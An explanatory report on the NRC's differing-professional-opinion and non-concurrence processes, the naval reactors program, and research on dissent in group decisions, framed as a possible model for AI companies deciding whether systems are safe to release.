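# Formal dissent and technical authority in nuclear regulation and naval reactors, and their use in AI companies

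## Who decides technical questions in nuclear organisations

In organisations that run or regulate nuclear reactors, a manager who is also responsible for a schedule or budget often decides technical disagreements. Two arrangements are meant to stop that manager from dismissing engineers' concerns. A formal dissent process lets an employee object in writing and requires the organisation to examine the objection and reply. A technical authority is an engineering body that can set and waive technical requirements and that project managers cannot overrule. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the best-documented dissent process, and the US Navy's reactor program is the usual example of a technical authority. Both arrangements are possible models for AI companies, where staff and managers can disagree about whether a system is safe to release.

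### A regulator and a builder

The NRC regulates the civilian use of nuclear materials in the United States. Its main jobs include issuing licences, carrying out inspections, making and enforcing regulations, and planning for incidents (NRC, 2026). It owns no power plants. A utility builds and runs a reactor and loses money every day the reactor stands idle, but the NRC decides whether the utility may run it and on what conditions. Five commissioners head the agency, and career engineers do the reviewing.

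The naval reactors program designs, builds, maintains and oversees the reactors that drive US submarines and aircraft carriers. According to *History of Naval Reactors*, the Navy set up its reactor branch in August 1948, and in February 1949 Captain Hyman Rickover became head of a matching branch at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of nuclear energy. The program is still joint, now between the Navy and the Department of Energy. It makes engineering choices that a regulator never makes. The NRC can refuse a utility's design or attach conditions to it, but it does not choose the coolant. The naval program chose pressurised water to cool the reactor in its first submarine, Nautilus, and liquid sodium for its second, Seawolf. Seawolf's steam generators leaked, and sodium reacts dangerously with water, so the program gave up liquid-metal cooling and in 1960 replaced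 Seawolf's reactor with a pressurised-water one.

A dissenting NRC engineer argues about somebody else's reactor, mostly from documents and inspections, while a dissenting naval engineer argues about a reactor that the program itself designed and has to keep working. NRC managers also face schedule pressure. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in 2025, set deadlines for licensing decisions, and the NRC quotes its instruction that the agency's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* recounts that another order, from February 2025, sent significant rules from independent agencies to the White House for review.

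### What the NRC measures a plant against

Every plant has a licensing basis, which consists of the rules that apply to it, the conditions in its licence, and the written commitments its owner has made to the agency. This includes the design basis, which is the functions the safety equipment must perform and the limits of what engineers designed it to handle, such as the strength of an earthquake or the size of a pipe break. Two plants of the same age can have quite different licensing bases because their sites differ and their owners made different commitments.

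Some of the requirements are general and public. In *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process*, Pollard (1976), an NRC project manager, attacked the agency's own reviews. The first safety problem on his list was containment isolation, the means of sealing off pipes that pass through the reactor building's wall. He based his discussion on General Design Criteria 54 to 57, which set the minimum requirements for those pipes. These are codified standards, meaning written technical criteria fixed before the dispute arose, and an outsider can check a plant against them.

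The written limits rest on a legal test. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC must find that a plant will give "adequate protection" to public health and safety before it grants a licence. Congress did not define the phrase numerically. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that adequate protection need not mean zero risk, and that the agency may not weigh cost in deciding what is adequate but may do so for safety measures beyond that level. The commissioners therefore decide what is adequate by judgement, and the agency ordinarily presumes that a plant which meets the regulations meets the test.

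A dissenting NRC engineer can therefore be right about a hazard and still lose. If an inspector is worried by something that breaks no regulation and no standard the plant's owner has accepted, the NRC's inspection manual directs the inspector to raise it with management. Management may then consider a backfit, which is a new requirement imposed on a plant that already has its licence. Unless the plant is out of compliance or falls short of adequate protection, the agency's long-standing backfit rule requires a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost, so showing that the hazard is real is not enough.

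The NRC is now rewriting many of these limits. gHale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that a September 2026 proposal would change licensing and oversight rules for existing and new plants. In a letter that month, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents in the revision. They asked what criteria the NRC uses to decide that a new requirement protects the public as well as the old one.

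### Managerial override

A managerial override is a decision by someone responsible for schedule, cost or output to set aside a technical judgement. Pressure for an override arose at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona when one of Unit 3's two emergency diesel generators, which supply power if the grid fails, exploded during a test run. According to *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017), the licence let the reactor run for ten days with one generator out, and the repair would take far longer. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62. The NRC approved the requests, and staff filed formal dissents against the approval.

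Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a persistent critic of the agency. The extra time may also have been sound engineering, since one generator still worked. But the question of relaxing the limit arose because of the repair schedule and the wish to keep the reactor running, not because of any new finding about generators. The formal dissents also came after the reactor had received its permission.

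### Five things a dissenter may have

"Protecting dissent" can mean five different things, and organisations commonly grant some of them and withhold others.

- The right to speak: a channel to someone with authority, and protection against reprisal (harm to job, pay or standing) for using it.
- The right to an independent review: someone other than the people who took the disputed position examines the objection.
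- The right to a reasoned written answer: the organisation must give its grounds for accepting or rejecting the objection.
- A place in the record: the objection goes into a file where a later reviewer, a licensing board or the public can find it.
- The power to stop a decision: the decision cannot take effect until the dissenter agrees or a higher authority rules.

In 1978, while the NRC was designing its own dissent policy, it collected examples from government and industry in *A Survey of Policies and Procedures*. The State Department had opened a Dissent Channel in 1971, which let any employee write to the Secretary of State without a supervisor's clearance. The head of the policy planning staff aimed to reply in writing within 30 days, or 60 for a very complex issue. Employees therefore had strong rights to speak and to get an answer, but there was little independent review because the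 answer came from the Secretary's own staff.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offered peer review of differing opinions, but employees declined to take part, reportedly because they feared reprisal. This account comes from John Nestor, an FDA doctor who had reason to be bitter. He was the first person to use the direct line to the commissioner that replaced peer review, and the agency then reassigned him. Even so, the episode is good evidence that a review panel is of little use to people who do not feel safe appearing before it. The NRC's researchers found no organisation with a set procedure for checking afterwards whether dissenters had suffered for dissenting, although everyone they consulted who had represented dissenters or investigated their cases called this check the most important step.

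Recording dissent is easier for an organisation, and several did so or were considering it. An FDA regulation required the file on any significant decision to show differences of opinion among the staff and how the agency resolved them. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, told senior staff in September 1977 that he wanted a dissenting statement attached to the recommendation it disputed, so that both would go up the management chain together. People outside the organisation can also use the record. In their 2026 letter, Kaptur and Murray also asked for every formal staff dissent from the current rule changes, with management's responses.

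None of the channels in the NRC survey gave an employee the power to stop anything. This seems deliberate, because the agency's criteria for a good process included a full discussion of its reasons when it would not change its decision "even though the view may have considerable merit". The NRC (2023) kept this approach in its current directive on the differing professional opinion (DPO), a written dissent from a position the agency has already adopted. A panel of knowledgeable colleagues reviews the dissent, and the dissenter receives a decision with its rationale. If the issue looks urgent for public safety, senior officials are to act "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to them.

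### Dissent, whistleblowing, petitions and vetoes

In early 1976, the Indian Point power station in New York drew several kinds of challenge within a few weeks, which makes it a convenient example for distinguishing them.

Internal dissent is professional disagreement that an employee raises with the employer. The 1978 survey defined a differing professional opinion (DPO) as one that departs from existing policy or a proposed staff view on a matter that could affect public health or safety. The agency has since separated disagreements over drafts from those over settled positions. An employee who disagrees with a draft can refuse to concur in it, and the DPO is for settled positions, as Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) explains. Dissent doesn't require that anyone has done something wrong, because two competent engineers can read the same data differently.

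The survey, following a 1977 report by Senator Patrick Leahy, defined a whistleblower as a federal employee who discloses waste, abuse or corruption outside the parent organisation. Robert Pollard came close to fitting this definition. He had coordinated the staff's licensing review of Indian Point's third reactor, and on 13 January 1976 he handed his supervisor his resignation. The NRC (1976) admitted in a press release that its chairman, William Anders, first heard of it minutes later from the CBS reporter Mike Wallace, who was filming an interview with him. Time's *Weighing the Evidence* reported that Pollard called the plants "an accident waiting to happen" and that the chairman of the company that built them replied that the station had run for twelve years without harming the public. A dissenter can take both routes, because under the 2023 directive, filing a DPO or declining to file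 one does not affect an employee's separate right to go to the inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel or Congress.

An outside party lacks an employee's access and does not face the same risks. In March 1976, the NRC (1976) wrote to a congressman about both Pollard's charges and a petition from the New York Public Interest Research Group on emergency plans at Indian Point. A catalogue entry that the NRC (2010) released much later describes the petition as a request for a show-cause order, which requires a licence holder to explain why the agency should not act against its licence. The group could demand a ruling on the plant but had no standing in the staff's internal argument.

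A veto is the power to stop, the fifth item on the list above, and it normally belongs to an office. The naval program's engineers have something like a veto because of their organisation's position, whereas an NRC employee who files a dissent is asking for reconsideration and must wait for the result.

The routes can also interfere with each other. The NRC noted in 1978 that, while a licensing case was pending, its rule against private communications barred staff members from taking a dissent on that case directly to the commissioners. They had to put the dissent in the formal record of the proceeding or send it to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an independent expert panel that Congress created to advise the commissioners on reactor hazards.

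### How the NRC's policy began

The NRC opened in January 1975, after Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, and it had no written policy on dissent. When Pollard resigned a year later, the agency publicly replied that, in its own judgement, other staff had already examined and resolved every safety issue he had raised so far. It also told its inspector to look into how employees' views reached the agency's leadership.

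Four weeks after the resignation, on 10 February 1976, Anders announced an open door policy under which any employee could bring a professional judgement to any commissioner without fear of retribution. In March the chairman of the ACRS told Congress that staff could telephone its members privately or write to them, anonymously if they wished. The committee also began asking at its meetings whether anyone on the staff disagreed. It may have fewer chances to ask in future. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), a reprinted agency announcement from November, describes a rule that limits the committee's reviews to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies.

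The open-door policy gave employees the right to speak but little else. In November 1976 the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, where Pollard had worked, went further. A staff member there who had argued an issue up the management chain without success could write a memorandum to the division director, who had to answer in writing with reasons. Both papers went to the ACRS and the public document room. Leahy's investigators found that other offices had no written guidelines for the open door, and that its success there depended on each office director's commitment. A law firm that studied the procedures in 1977 called them ambiguous and slow. When the agency asked its office directors about appointing an ombudsman to make sure staff views were heard, they generally agreed that the post would be ineffective and inefficient.

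The agency then published a draft for comment, the NRC's *Proposed policy and procedures for differing professional opinions*. Under the draft, every employee would have both a right and a duty to speak up, managers would pursue each opinion to a resolution, and the public would see the employee's statement together with the agency's final response. A later review panel, in the NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions*, dated the open door to 1976 and the formal dissent policy to 1980. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) also dates the policy to 1980. Writers give either year as the start of the NRC's dissent system, depending on whether they mean the open door or the written procedure.

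## The case for protecting a minority technical view

Most people who use a dissent process have already lost the argument among colleagues who know the subject, so an organisation needs a reason to spend more time on their objections. The usual case has four premises: experts who agree tend to make the same mistakes, managers have reasons to discount warnings, the person who disagrees sometimes knows something the others don't, and hearing that person out prevents enough harm from accidents to justify the time it takes. The third premise has the best experimental support. The fourth depends on quantities that are hard to estimate.

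### Agreement counts for less than it seems

When ten engineers approve a calculation and one objects, the ten approvals are weaker evidence than ten separate judgments would be, because engineers who trained in similar departments and use the same computer codes tend to make the same mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources gives only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, where the experts are equally good and every pair's errors have the same correlation r, n experts give as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. With r at 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under two.

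People who never confer can still err on the same problems. One way to make software reliable is to have several teams write the same program and use the majority output, which works well only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions from one specification, and each version went through a million tests. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but several failed together on substantially more tests than independence would predict. Reviewers in one agency do talk to each other, so their errors are probably more alike than the programmers' were.

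People also sometimes only appear to agree. *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online* reviews research on real juries showing that some jurors vote with the majority while privately preferring another verdict. In classic conformity experiments, a single dissenter greatly reduced the pressure to conform.

Experts who trained in the same places may make the same errors, which is a reason to examine a dissenter's objection on its merits instead of counting how many experts are on each side. This does not make the dissenter right, and the dissenter usually trained in those places too and may share most of those errors.

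### Managers and unwelcome warnings

The premise about managers has less direct evidence. Psychologists have studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more resources into a failing course of action. But Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, wrote that little was known about how decision makers handle information after getting bad news about a choice they made earlier. The evidence on groups is stronger. Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2000) describe a tendency for groups to search for information that supports what most members already favour.

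Rank also affects whether a group accepts a correct view. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) describes a 1950s experiment with Navy bomber crews in which one member knew the correct answer to a problem. When that member was the pilot, 94 percent of the group accepted the answer, compared with 80 percent for the navigator and 63 percent for the gunner. Nobody in the experiment had a budget to protect, so a junior engineer may lose credibility even without schedule pressure. Still, discounting the gunner could be sensible if gunners are usually less reliable on such questions.

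The evidence for the effect of schedule and cost comes mostly from individual cases, such as the Palo Verde generator or the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Before Columbia was lost, managers turned down engineers' requests for images of possible damage. Cases like Columbia are famous because they ended badly, and nobody keeps a matching list of warnings that managers were right to ignore. Dissenters also have biases, since an engineer who has spent years on a model has a stake in it. The evidence therefore supports only a modest premise, that the person who answers for the schedule should not be the only judge of a warning that threatens it, but this is enough to justify an independent review.

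### What only one person knows

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people deciding whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each weighs two incriminating facts against one exonerating fact, so all three vote guilty. If they had shared what they knew, they would have found three exonerating facts against two incriminating ones. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

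Groups are bad at hidden profiles, which are problems where no member alone has enough information to identify the best option. In the original 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, 83 percent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18 percent did when the experimenters divided it among them. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) examined whether disagreement helps.

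Experimenters had students choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. But each student's sheet listed only three of the best candidate's good points along with all three bad ones, while it listed all four good points and only two bad ones for each weaker candidate. After the students had studied their sheets and stated a preference, the experimenters put them into groups of three based on those preferences.

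| Group before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagree, and all are wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagree, and one is right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member has all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Even a dissenter who was wrong improved a group's odds of making the right choice. Groups with disagreement talked for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for the others, and brought up 71 percent of the available facts, compared with 54 percent. More of their discussion concerned the candidate nobody had favoured. A dissenter who was right helped much more, but 16 of the 42 groups that had one still made the wrong choice.

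The gain from a wrong dissenter is less secure than the table suggests. It only just reached statistical significance, and in the 1985 experiment groups with two opposing factions did no better than groups that agreed (12 percent against 24). The experimenters also told the students that one candidate was clearly the best and that they could identify it by pooling what they knew, which nobody can promise engineers who disagree about a model. The benefit of sharing information holds more widely. *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's analysis of 72 studies covering 4,795 groups, found that teams that shared more information performed better under every condition it examined.

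### Sincere dissent and the devil's advocate

The best-known evidence against having a manager simply appoint someone to disagree comes from the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. The researchers had written in advance all the messages that each participant saw. Participants favoured a low award and learned that two others agreed. The fourth member either agreed too, argued sincerely for a high award, or argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate gave identical arguments. Participants then listed their thoughts. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced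 the devil's advocate came up with more reasons for their own position.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then examined solutions as well as thoughts. Groups worked on a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every condition. She was a sincere dissenter in one condition and a devil's advocate in the other three, where her real opinion was unknown, known to be the opposite of her argument, or known to match it. The last condition is the closest comparison with sincere dissent, because participants knew she believed her argument and the only difference was that she had been asked to make it. Only the sincere dissenter led participants to produce more and better solutions. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a part because they cannot change that person's mind.

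If this is right, an organisation cannot produce useful dissent by assigning it and has to rely on people who already disagree, which is a strong reason to protect them. But Nemeth measured thoughts and proposed solutions, which do not show whether a group reached the correct decision. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also cite reviews in which devil's advocacy improved group decisions.

Other experiments suggest that role-played dissent is weaker than real disagreement but still has some use. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in which real disagreement prevented one-sided searches for information better than a devil's advocate did. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups were less inclined to keep funding a losing option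 when they had both real disagreement and an appointed advocate. An appointed advocate may therefore help people who already disagree to press their case. In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth herself praised an investment firm whose staff spend several days writing out why a purchase they have just chosen is a mistake.

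### Disagreement in working teams

The strongest evidence against this case comes from studies of real teams. Yuan, Yin and Sun, in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, combined 268 samples and found that teams with more task conflict, meaning disagreement about the content and goals of the work, performed slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.09. An earlier analysis had put the correlation at −0.23, and De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict*, had put it near zero. Conflict over personalities and status did much more damage, and it often accompanies disagreement about the work.

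Yuan and colleagues estimated that the correlation varies widely around the average, from −0.48 to 0.30 across most settings. It was more negative when teams rated their own performance and when researchers measured conflict and performance at the same time, so some of the negative correlation may arise because poor performance causes conflict. De Wit and colleagues found a more favourable relationship when the outcome was decision quality, which is closer to what a dissent process is meant to improve.

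The surveys also measure how much a team argues in general, whereas a formal dissent sends one dispute to people outside the team to judge. This difference is a reasonable defence of formal procedures, although the surveys did not test them. The correlations are still a good reason not to encourage conflict for its own sake.

### What a review may cost

The benefits of a dissent process can outweigh its burdens even when nearly everyone who uses it is mistaken. The most common practical objection, that most dissents are wrong, may well be true, but it is not enough reason to reject the process.

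In this example, which uses invented figures, one dissent in twenty is right. Each right dissent identifies a flaw that adds a 1-in-500 chance of a $20 billion accident over a plant's remaining life. Finding the flaw is worth $40 million on average, leaving aside the cost of the repair. The organisation must pay for twenty reviews to find it, so the process breaks even if each review costs $2 million.

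That assumes perfect reviewers. If they recognise only half of the right dissents, the limit falls to $1 million. They will also uphold some wrong ones. Suppose they do so one time in ten, and each unnecessary fix costs $5 million. Nineteen wrong dissents then lead to 1.9 unnecessary fixes on average, which adds $475,000 to the cost of each of the twenty reviews. The limit is now $525,000, or about two and a half years of an engineer's time at $200,000 a year. In general, a review pays if

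cost of review < p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × F

where p is the share of dissents that are right, d is the chance that reviewers recognise a right one, L is the loss avoided, f is the chance that they uphold a wrong one, and F is the cost of acting on it. With these figures, the right-hand side turns negative when fewer than about one dissent in 41 is right. Below that point the process loses money even if the reviews are free, because of the unnecessary fixes.

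A second objection is that reviewers could be doing other safety work, and people at the NRC have complained that dissents there consume too many resources. The objection is fair, because hazards the reviewers would otherwise have found may go unnoticed, and that loss may be greater than the reviewers' salaries. The natural response is to screen dissents quickly first and save full reviews for the serious ones, but a hurried screener may reject an important dissent.

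Dissenters can also use a review process to delay a decision they dislike. If the decision has to wait for the review and each day of delay costs $100,000, a little over five days uses up the whole $525,000. This is an argument against letting every dissenter stop a decision. It is a weaker argument against review, because a review can go ahead while the decision takes effect. But then a dissenter who is right may win only after the hazard exists.

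The hardest number to estimate is p. If the flaw in the example goes unrepaired, there is a 499 in 500 chance that no accident follows and the rejected dissenter appears to have been wrong. A long record of rejected dissents and no accidents is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the dissents had merit.

The formula also leaves out the benefit of wrong dissents. O'Connor and Nemeth (2019) argue in *Better Than Individuals?* that dissent improves thinking even when the dissenter is wrong and the group does not value that person. In the pilot-selection experiment, though, members disagreed before the group had decided anything. That is closer to refusing to concur in a draft than to filing a DPO, so refusing to concur is probably the better way to get this benefit.

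### A fair hearing for people who are wrong

Defenders of dissent policies often conflate the claim that dissent improves decisions with the claim that dissenters deserve a fair hearing even when it doesn't. The experiments and the arithmetic address the first claim. The second is about fairness. The NRC's early draft policy gave employees a duty to speak up as well as a right. An employer that requires people to report their honest technical judgement treats them unfairly if it then ignores or punishes them for doing so, whether one dissent in twenty is right or one in a thousand.

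The two claims justify different things. Fairness requires an organisation to listen to dissenters, answer them in writing with reasons, and protect them from reprisal. It does not require a half-million-dollar review of every objection or give anyone a veto. If better decisions were the only aim, an organisation could dismiss weak objections without explanation and reward only dissenters who turned out to be right.

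Both claims, however, support protecting all dissenters from reprisal. Nobody, including the dissenters, knows in advance which of the twenty is right. If managers punish the nineteen who turn out to be wrong, the twentieth has good reason to keep quiet.

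## How the NRC handles a differing professional opinion

Under the NRC's 2023 directive, a differing professional opinion (DPO) goes to a panel and then to a senior manager, who decides. An employee who disagrees with the decision can appeal to the top of the agency. In March 2026 the agency cut the time allowed for a decision by more than four fifths. Most of the process predates the directive and follows a review the agency held in 2001 and 2002.

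### One review instead of two

Before that review, a dissent could go through two rounds. The agency intended the first, for a "differing professional view", to be informal and take 49 days. An employee who was still unhappy could then file a formal DPO. Each office handled its own cases. William Travers, then the executive director for operations and the agency's most senior career manager, told the commissioners in *Revision of Management Directive 10.159, Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (1999) that the staff planned to keep it that way.

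In 2001 the executive director asked a group of senior managers and a union representative to examine the system. According to the NRC's 2002 report of their work, they read the files of all 47 cases since 1994 and interviewed 19 people who had filed or reviewed a dissent. They concluded that the informal round often involved as much paperwork, staff time and delay as a DPO, so a dissenter in effect went through a formal process twice. No single official was responsible for the system, and offices frequently missed the 49-day goal. Some were slow to hand a case over to the right office. Reviewers put their other work first, and the list of issues sometimes grew during a review.

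The group recommended a single formal review, a short written appeal that would not need another panel, and one program manager to run the system. It wanted the agency to finish every case within 120 calendar days, with rare exceptions. The NRC rewrote its directive in 2004 to carry out these recommendations and those of a 2000 audit by its inspector general.

The 2002 review also gives a rough idea of how often dissents are useful. The reviewers judged that 13 of the 47 filings had contributed enough to deserve recognition, although the agency had already recognised only six of those 13. They proposed awards for two dissenters whose filings had changed and improved regulatory decisions. Thirteen in 47 is more than a quarter, far above the one in twenty in the invented cost example. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because a filing can be useful without exposing a serious hazard,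 and most of the judges were managers. Still, the review's figure makes it hard to believe that nearly all dissents waste the agency's time.

### From conversation to formal filing

Under the 2023 procedure, an employee should first discuss the disagreement with a supervisor or with the managers responsible for the disputed position. These talks have no time limit, and nobody has to keep a record of them. An employee can skip the talks only if special circumstances prevented them.

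If talking does not resolve the disagreement, the employee fills in a form, describing the agency's position, explaining the objection, predicting what will happen if the agency keeps its position, and proposing alternatives. The employee also rates the issue high, medium or low for urgency, safety significance and complexity, and can list suitable panel members in order of preference. Employees may do this during working hours, but they must agree with their supervisor on how much time to spend.

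The program manager then screens the filing with the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the program. They turn away disagreements over drafts, matters that the commissioners are already reviewing, personnel grievances and allegations of misconduct. If they reject a filing, they have to explain why and suggest another route. The 2023 directive introduced a "Tiger Team" of experts from across the agency who can give quick advice, for example on whether an issue is new or how large the panel should be.

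At this stage the program manager may attempt a rapid resolution, usually a meeting between the employee and the manager who would decide the case. If they agree on a way forward, the employee can withdraw the filing, which closes the case. This can save months of work when the dispute rests on a misunderstanding or the manager agrees with the objection. But a junior engineer may have to meet with a senior manager before any independent colleague has reviewed the argument. The agency also keeps withdrawn filings for internal use only and leaves them off the web page where staff can see how other cases ended.

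### The panel, the decision and the appeal

A panel normally has three members, including one from the employee's list if the employee supplied names. The panel first writes a short summary of the issues and sends it to the employee for comment and agreement. The members then read records, interview people and, if necessary, ask for help from other offices, the ACRS or outside experts such as the national laboratories. They send their report to the manager who will decide the case, with a copy to the employee.

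That manager is normally the director of the office or the administrator of the region that produced the disputed document, though a deputy may decide instead. The manager explains the decision in a memorandum to the employee, in enough detail for an independent reader to follow the reasoning. If the agency decides to make changes as a result, managers assign the work separately, set completion dates and keep the employee informed of progress.

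The goals for each stage total 135 business days: ten for screening, ten for rapid resolution, ten to set up the panel, 75 for its report and 30 for the decision. That is about 190 calendar days, more than 50% longer than the limit the 2002 reviewers wanted. An employee then has 15 business days to appeal, and the agency aims to rule within 77. A dissenter who used every stage could wait 227 business days, or nearly eleven months, even if everyone met the goals. Senior officials can also extend these goals.

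An appeal goes to the executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the office involved reports directly to them. The manager who made the decision writes a statement on the contested points. The official hearing the appeal can review the case in any way, does not have to appoint another panel, and makes the final ruling.

The employee's appeal should focus on technical flaws in the decision. The 2002 reviewers proposed letting appeals also challenge procedural weaknesses, but the 2023 directive does not mention these. An employee whose main complaint is that the panel was careless or unfair therefore has to show that this led to a technical mistake.

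### Limits on what a dissent can achieve

The panel's report does not bind the manager who decides. Even if all three members side with the employee, the manager can reject the objection as long as the memorandum gives reasons. A fair defence of this arrangement is that the manager, not the panel, will have to answer for the result. The panel members and the employee will all read the memorandum, which makes a careless override embarrassing but does not prevent one.

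The panel also has to stay within the agreed summary of issues. Adding an issue later requires approval from both the director of the Office of Enforcement and the deciding manager. This rule addresses the 2002 reviewers' complaint about cases growing. However, an engineer who discovers halfway through that the real flaw is in a neighbouring calculation may have to start again with a new filing. Panel members who notice another problem can report it to the responsible director in a separate memorandum.

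Once the NRC has considered an issue, it will not accept the same issue again without significant new information. Without this rule, an employee could file the same objection every year. But the rule also makes mistakes in the original review harder to correct. If the agency had all the evidence and misread it, the appeal is the employee's last chance within the program to challenge that reading.

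Contractors can file a DPO but cannot appeal the decision, which usually comes from the head of the office that holds the disputed position. Commissioners and certain staff with policy-making roles cannot use the program, and a lawyer who represents the agency in a case cannot use it to dispute the issues in that case.

Employees who file a differing professional opinion have to carry out tasks that follow from the final decision even if they still think it is wrong.

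### Rules that protect the submitter

Several rules keep the submitter's superiors off the panel. The chair must be a senior executive or senior adviser, normally from outside the office deciding the case. The chair can never be the submitter's immediate supervisor or that supervisor's boss, and no panel member should have authority over the submitter. The agency also avoids, "to the extent possible", appointing people who helped form the disputed position. That qualification matters in a small specialty, where the people who understand a calculation may be the ones who did it. Only the executive director can approve an exception to these rules.

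The panel should not consider the submitter's motives or qualifications. An engineer who files out of resentment towards a manager may still be right about a valve, and a panel that looked into motives would soon be judging the engineer instead of the technical issue. It would also discourage other people from filing. Excluding qualifications is more debatable, since expertise is usually some evidence about who is right. But the panel members are supposed to know enough to judge the argument themselves, so they need that evidence less than a layperson would.

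An employee who wants to remain unknown can give an unsigned DPO to a manager or to the program manager, who files it as a surrogate and passes messages between the employee and the agency. The agency warns that it cannot always keep the employee's identity secret. Anyone can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act, and colleagues may guess who wrote a very specialised objection. The program does not accept a filing if nobody knows who wrote it, but the agency may refer it to its investigators.

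The directive prohibits reprisal by managers and colleagues and bars managers from counting a filing against anyone in a performance appraisal. A supervisor may still pursue a personnel action unrelated to the filing, so disputes can arise over whether an action is unrelated.

### Objecting before a decision is final

An employee who objects to a draft uses a different process, non-concurrence, which the NRC (2020) described in a separate directive. NRC documents circulate among staff for approval, or concurrence, before a manager signs them. The document's author, contributors, reviewers and anyone on the approval list can refuse to concur and record their reasons on a form, but contractors cannot.

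One official, rather than a panel, is responsible for the response to a non-concurrence. This is normally the senior executive directly above the person who will sign the document, who appoints a coordinator to gather views and draft a reply. The employee can ask for a written evaluation with reasons. The signer must normally wait for the responsible official to approve the response, and may sign earlier only in rare cases, after coordinating with the director of the Office of Enforcement. Managers must not blame the employee for the delay.

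Non-concurrence reaches more people than a DPO, and at a more useful time, before the agency issues the document. The completed form goes to everyone on the approval list, and colleagues who have already approved the document can change their minds. If the document goes to the commissioners, the form must go with it. An employee whose objection is rejected at this stage can still file a DPO on the same issue after the document is issued.

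An employee who doesn't want to approve a draft can also ask to be taken off the approval list. The supervisor has to tell the signer about the disagreement, but nobody has to evaluate it, and the final document doesn't show it.

Under the Open Door Policy, any employee can discuss any work-related concern with any manager, without a form or a panel. Employees do not have to use the policy before filing a DPO, and they can use it while a DPO is under review.

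### The March 2026 revision

The pressure for faster reviews came partly from Congress, which passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up the licensing of new reactors. The Act required the NRC to make a dissent's effect on decisions and schedules proportionate to its safety significance. The NRC addresses this requirement in a section of *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025), a report to Congress that the Act required. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a nonprofit that promotes advanced reactors, made a similar recommendation after a workshop.

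Mike King, the current executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that employees use the two formal processes about ten times a year or fewer. He thought the agency had been slow to resolve these cases and that many of the issues were not very significant for safety. The revision took effect on 6 March 2026.

| | Earlier rules | From 6 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a DPO decision | 135 business days | 11 to 21 business days |
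| Time for a non-concurrence | No fixed limit; cases had taken 59 business days | 11 to 15 business days |
| Safety significance | The submitter rates it, and experts may advise | Staff rank every case with a screening tool and give more resources to the significant ones |
| Repeated issues | The agency rejects them unless there is significant new information | Staff check for an earlier answer before starting work |
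| Reviewers' time | Reviewers do the work alongside their other duties | Reviewers work on the case full time |

The 135-day goal and the goals for its stages therefore no longer hold, since a panel that takes 75 days to report cannot meet a 21-day limit. Non-concurrence now has its own time limit instead of following the document's due date. Reviewers no longer fit cases around their normal work. The check for repeated issues changes less, because the 2023 directive already excluded such issues.

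Nuclear News reports no change to how panel members are chosen, the manager's freedom to reject the panel's report, surrogate filing or the appeal. But some of the 2023 steps fit badly with the new deadlines. The 2023 rules gave a submitter up to ten business days to comment on the summary of issues, nearly half of the longest time now allowed for the whole case. If the 77-day goal for appeals still stands, an appeal can take more than three times as long as the original decision.

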